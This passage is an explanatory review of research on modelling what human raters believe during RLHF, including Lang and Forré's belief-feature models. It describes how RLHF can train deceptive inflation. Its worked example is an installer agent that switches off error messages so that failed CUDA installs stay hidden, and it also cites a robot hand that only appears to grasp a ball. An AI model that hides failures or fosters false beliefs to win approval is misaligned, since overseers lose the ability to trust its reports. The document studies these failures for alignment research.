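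For text, reading speed and answer length would make it harder to infer the strength of a rater's preference from response time. Response time also would not reveal a systematic bias. A rater who finds a confident falsehood convincing may choose it quickly, and the model would then infer a strong preference from the short response time.

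## 2024 to 2026: modelling what raters believe

Casper and colleagues described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. In some videos, the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, and the judges approved those attempts.

The judges wanted the hand to grasp the ball and thought it had. A standard reward model learns from their approval that being in front of the ball is good. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating the approval as a response to what the judges believed the hand had done. A system given those beliefs could infer that people value grasping, and reward the hand for grasping.

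This requires a belief model, a description of what the rater thinks the system did. A belief model makes it possible to learn from the judges' mistaken votes, which a reliability weight could at most discard.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters often miss much of what an AI system does. For example, a ChatGPT user who clicks the thumbs-up button may not have seen the web pages the model used. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF does in such cases.

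Their raters follow the Boltzmann formula, but apply it to what they believe. Let s be everything the system did, G(s) its total reward, and o the part that the rater sees. The rater gives each possible s a probability, B(s|o), and judges o by its apparent value:

A(o) = Σ B(s|o) G(s), where the sum runs over every possible s.

The probability that the rater prefers o to o′ is then

P(o over o′) = σ(β(A(o) − A(o′))).

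Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything. If a given behaviour always looks the same to the rater, a reward model trained on unlimited votes will learn how good the behaviour looks, A(o), instead of how good it is, G(s). The bonus b from the earlier derivation is then A(o) − G(s), the amount by which the rater overestimates the behaviour.

These errors would average out if raters knew exactly how the system tends to behave and reasoned perfectly about it. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic.

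### Deception and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure how much raters overestimate a system on average, and separately how much they underestimate it. They then compare the system that RLHF produces with the one that is truly best, and define two ways in which RLHF can go wrong:

- **Deceptive inflation.** Raters overestimate the RLHF system more than the best one, and it looks better to them.
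- **Overjustification.** Raters underestimate the RLHF system less than the best one, but its true reward is lower.

Deceptive inflation does not require intent to deceive. Overjustification is like a PhD student spending a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They prove that if each behaviour always looks the same to the rater, and RLHF's favourite system differs from the best one in both looks and true reward, at least one of these failures must occur. The reason is that

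average apparent value = average true value + average overestimate − average underestimate.

Raters value the RLHF system more highly than the best system, but its true value is lower. They must therefore overestimate it more, which is called deceptive inflation, or underestimate it less, which is called overjustification.

One of their examples is an AI agent that installs software while the user reads a log. Installing some drivers is worth 1 point, and adding a package called CUDA is worth another 10. A failed attempt to add CUDA loses 5 points if the log shows the error. If the agent runs the command with error messages switched off, a failure loses 6 points, because the user dislikes hidden errors.

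Suppose the attempt succeeds half the time. With normal logging, the average reward is 1 + 5 − 2.5 = 3.5, and with errors hidden it is 1 + 5 − 3 = 3, so the agent should use normal logging. But when the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If the user thinks these are equally likely, a hidden failure has an apparent value of 1 − 0.5 × 6 = −2, although its true value is −5. The average apparent value of hiding errors is then (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, which is higher than the 3.5 for normal logging, so RLHF trains the agent to hide them. With these numbers, RLHF would stop training the agent to hide errors only if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 83% when the log doesn't mention CUDA.

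A user's suspicion can also lead RLHF to train the wrong behavior. Suppose the attempt succeeds only 10% of the time, and the user is 90% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The agent should stop after the drivers, which is worth 1. But stopping leaves a silent log, with an apparent value of 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5 on average, and its apparent value is the same. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, a behavior called overjustification, because the logged attempt looks better on average than a silent log.

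Direct preference optimisation has the same problems, since it learns from the same votes.

### What votes reveal when the beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues prove that if a researcher knows what raters believe and fits the reward using the formula for A(o), unlimited votes determine the total reward up to a constant and what they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity is the set of changes to the reward that don't alter the apparent value of anything raters see.

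Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages. The votes therefore determine only an average of the values of success with the messages on and with them off. A learner could greatly overrate successes with the messages off, underrate ordinary successes to compensate, and still predict every vote. It would then train the agent to hide errors, even with a perfect model of the user's beliefs. In a similar example with a different package, the votes leave no ambiguity.

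The researchers tested this with simulated raters in four versions of the two examples. Standard RLHF did not find the best behaviour in any of them. A version that took account of the raters' beliefs found it in three, but the researchers attribute one success to luck, because the votes did not determine which behaviour was best. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. The researchers also describe a case where some rewards that fit both the votes and the beliefs lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

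This was a small proof of concept in which the researchers specified both the raters' beliefs and their values. Real people also do not assign a probability to every possible sequence of events. Lang and colleagues suggested that practical work should instead model what people believe about the features they care about.

### Believed features

Lang and Forré developed this suggestion. In their model, each behaviour has a true strength λᵢ for every feature i, such as correctness or clarity. The rater believes that the strength is εᵢ, which may be different, and values each unit of the feature at vᵢ. Then

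true value = Σ λᵢvᵢ, and rating = Σ εᵢvᵢ.

The difference between the rating and the true value is Σ (εᵢ − λᵢ)vᵢ. This is the bonus b again, but it now depends on the same values vᵢ as the true value. Votes alone could not separate b from r, but a researcher who knows the true and believed strengths may be able to solve for the values.

Suppose a rater values correctness at 2 and clarity at 1. Answer X is clear but wrong, and the rater believes it is correct. Answer Y is correct but unclear, and the rater recognises both qualities.

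| Answer | Truly correct | Believed correct | Clear | Rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

At face value, X wins by 3 to 2. A system that knows the rater's beliefs can instead write the ratings as two equations:

value of correctness + value of clarity = 3 (from X)
value of correctness = 2 (from Y)

Clarity is therefore worth 1. Applying these values to the answers' actual qualities gives X a value of 1 and Y a value of 2, so Y ranks higher. The system learned this from a rater who preferred X, without anyone correcting the rater's mistake. However, it needed the information that X was wrong, so the method requires a source of knowledge about the answers that is better than the rater's.

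If the rater sees only answers like X, every rating is 3, and the system learns only that the two values add up to 3, however many ratings it gets. Correctness could be worth 2 and clarity 1, which would make Y better, or the reverse, which would make X better.

Lang and Forré mostly assume that raters give exact scores, but RLHF usually collects comparisons, which provide less information. Comparing X with Y shows only that X's rating is 1 higher. Since the rater believes both answers are correct, this difference gives the value of clarity but not of correctness. To learn the value of correctness, the system would also need an answer that the rater believes is wrong. A clear but obviously wrong answer Z would be rated 1, and the gap of 2 between X and Z would give the value of correctness.

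### When the assumed beliefs are wrong

The system can tolerate some error about the rater's beliefs. If it assumed that the rater was only 70% convinced that X was correct, it would calculate the value of clarity as 3 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, and Y would still win by 2 to 1.6. If it assumed 40%, clarity would come out at 2.2 and X would win. Assuming 0% means assuming that the rater noticed the error, which gives the face-value result of 3 to 2.

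Lang and colleagues prove a more general result for their version of the model. If the votes leave no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the reward. The bound on the reward error is larger when very different rewards predict nearly the same votes.

### When ratings are enough

A belief model is complete if the ratings determine the true value of every possible behaviour. Lang and Forré prove that this is the case whenever we can write the true features of each behaviour as a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw. In the example, with correctness listed first, X's true features are (0, 1), and

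(0, 1) = (1, 1) − (1, 0),

which is what the rater believed about X minus what the rater believed about Y. The true value of X is therefore the rating of X minus the rating of Y, or 3 − 2 = 1. With only answers like X, the rater always believes (1, 1), and no multiple of that equals (0, 1).

This condition is also necessary if the rater's values could be anything. If a researcher knows something about the values in advance, fewer ratings may be enough. For instance, a researcher who knows that the rater values correctness twice as much as clarity could work out both values from a single rating of X.

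Completeness can hold even when raters miss some problems. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a person rates four pieces of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. It is impossible to tell from these ratings how much the person dislikes vulnerabilities, and a system could even learn to reward them. Adding a fifth piece of code, in which the person does spot a vulnerability, solves the problem, even though the person still misses the first one.

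The method can learn how much a kind of flaw matters only if raters notice that kind of flaw at least sometimes, or if researchers have some other information about how much it matters.

### Models that cover the true one

Nobody has a list of every feature a rater cares about, let alone a measure of how strongly the rater believes each one is present. Lang and Forré therefore ask when a different model can replace the true model of the rater's beliefs.

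A replacement belief model covers the true one if, whatever the rater's values are, some set of values in the replacement gives every behaviour the same rating and the same true value. The replacement can use completely different features. If it is also complete, any set of values in it that fits the ratings will give every behaviour its correct true value.

A more flexible model covers more possibilities but tends to leave more ambiguity. In Lang and Forré's example, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and presses a button. The rater watches from below, can't see which row the hand is in, and doesn't care which way up the scene is. A model that gives every arrangement its own value covers the rater's model but leaves some values undetermined. If the researcher adds the assumption that rotated or mirrored arrangements have equal value, the ambiguity disappears.

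### Reading beliefs from a foundation model

For real tasks, Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data), such as a language model. Such a model computes long lists of numbers, called internal representations, when it processes a text. Other researchers have found that many human concepts correspond to weighted sums of these numbers. If that holds for everything a rater cares about, the numbers could serve as features without anyone having to name those concepts.

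The method would work as follows:

1. Give the model what the rater saw, in a way that makes its internal numbers reflect what the rater believed.
2. Find weights for these numbers that predict the ratings.
3. Give the model the full behaviour, and apply the same weights to the new numbers to estimate the true value.
4. Use this estimate as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Lang and Forré call the matching of beliefs in step 1 the most speculative part. Matching is easiest when the raters' only limitation is missing information. In the CUDA example, training would be ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model would get only the log, as the raters did, while it learned to predict their ratings.

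Modelling raters' beliefs is harder when they see everything but do not understand it, as with answer X. The researchers suggest telling the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a version from partway through its training, which might make similar mistakes. But a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal numbers. Some studies have found that these numbers can indicate whether a statement is true even when the model's output is false. If the numbers for X still indicated that it was wrong, step 2 would attribute the whole rating of 3 to clarity, and X would win again. The version from partway through training might not make the same mistakes as people.

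Comparisons cause a further problem, because they reveal ratings only up to a constant. With a foundation model's features, that constant may change when the weights are applied to the full behaviour instead of what raters saw. Lang and Forré say that only experiments can show how much this matters.

### What is new since 2016

The false-belief models of 2016 and 2018 rested on the same idea, that people's choices make sense given what they believe.

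| Work | What the person may be wrong about | Where the system gets the belief | Other errors in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues (2016) | Whether a restaurant is open | Infers it together with the person's values | Noise and temptation |
| Reddy and colleagues (2018) | How a game responds to the controls | Learns it from tasks with known goals | Noise |
| Lang and colleagues | What an AI system did | The researcher supplies it | Noise |
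| Lang and Forré | Which features the behaviour has | The researcher supplies it, or a foundation model approximates it | None in the main theory |

The newer models concern something that has already happened, so a program does not have to simulate how the rater plans, which took so much computation in 2016. They also describe how RLHF can train a system to create the false beliefs that earn it high ratings. The older work did not have to consider this danger because Alice's and Beth's beliefs about restaurants did not depend on the system studying them.

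Unlike the programs of 2016 and 2018, which estimated people's beliefs from what they did, the theory of 2024 and 2025 mostly takes the beliefs as given. Lang and colleagues cite Evans and colleagues' paper as evidence that people are not Boltzmann-rational, but assume Boltzmann rationality anyway. They call the assumption optimistic because they expect problems with real raters to be at least as bad. In these models, a rater who sees that an answer is mere flattery but gives in to temptation would count as valuing flattery.

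Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also remains. The ratings of 3 and 2 fit a rater who missed the error in X and values clarity at 1, but they fit equally well a rater who noticed the error and values clarity at 3. We therefore cannot tell from the ratings which belief model to use, and the choice matters because Y is better for the first rater and X is better for the second.

Researchers need other evidence to settle this. They could ask raters what they think happened, or use calibration tasks with known answers, but this would help only with features that someone can check, such as whether code runs or a quotation is real. Lang and Forré point out that a belief model is useful only if it is easier to find than the values themselves. In a trivial model whose only feature is "goodness", specifying that feature would already require knowing what the rater values.

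### Tests of belief modelling

A limited search found no test of these belief models with human raters and no attempt to carry out the foundation-model proposal. The only experiments it found were the simulations by Lang and colleagues.

The closest recent work is a theoretical paper, *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026). It studies a learning system that cannot directly observe everything that matters, such as a user's goals and beliefs. The system estimates these hidden facts with a model learned from data, then fits a Bradley-Terry reward to its estimates. The paper therefore models the learner's uncertainty rather than the rater's.

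Zolnouri and Cayci prove an upper bound on the error in the learned reward. Part of this bound shrinks as people make more comparisons, but more comparisons do not remove the part caused by mistakes in the learned model. The proof requires old estimation errors to fade quickly enough, and the experiments use synthetic data.

Lang and Forré suggest starting with simulated raters whose features and beliefs the researchers know. They also suggest testing the weakest assumption on its own by checking whether a prompt to think like a human evaluator changes the concepts researchers can read from a model's activations. That experiment would not require reinforcement learning.
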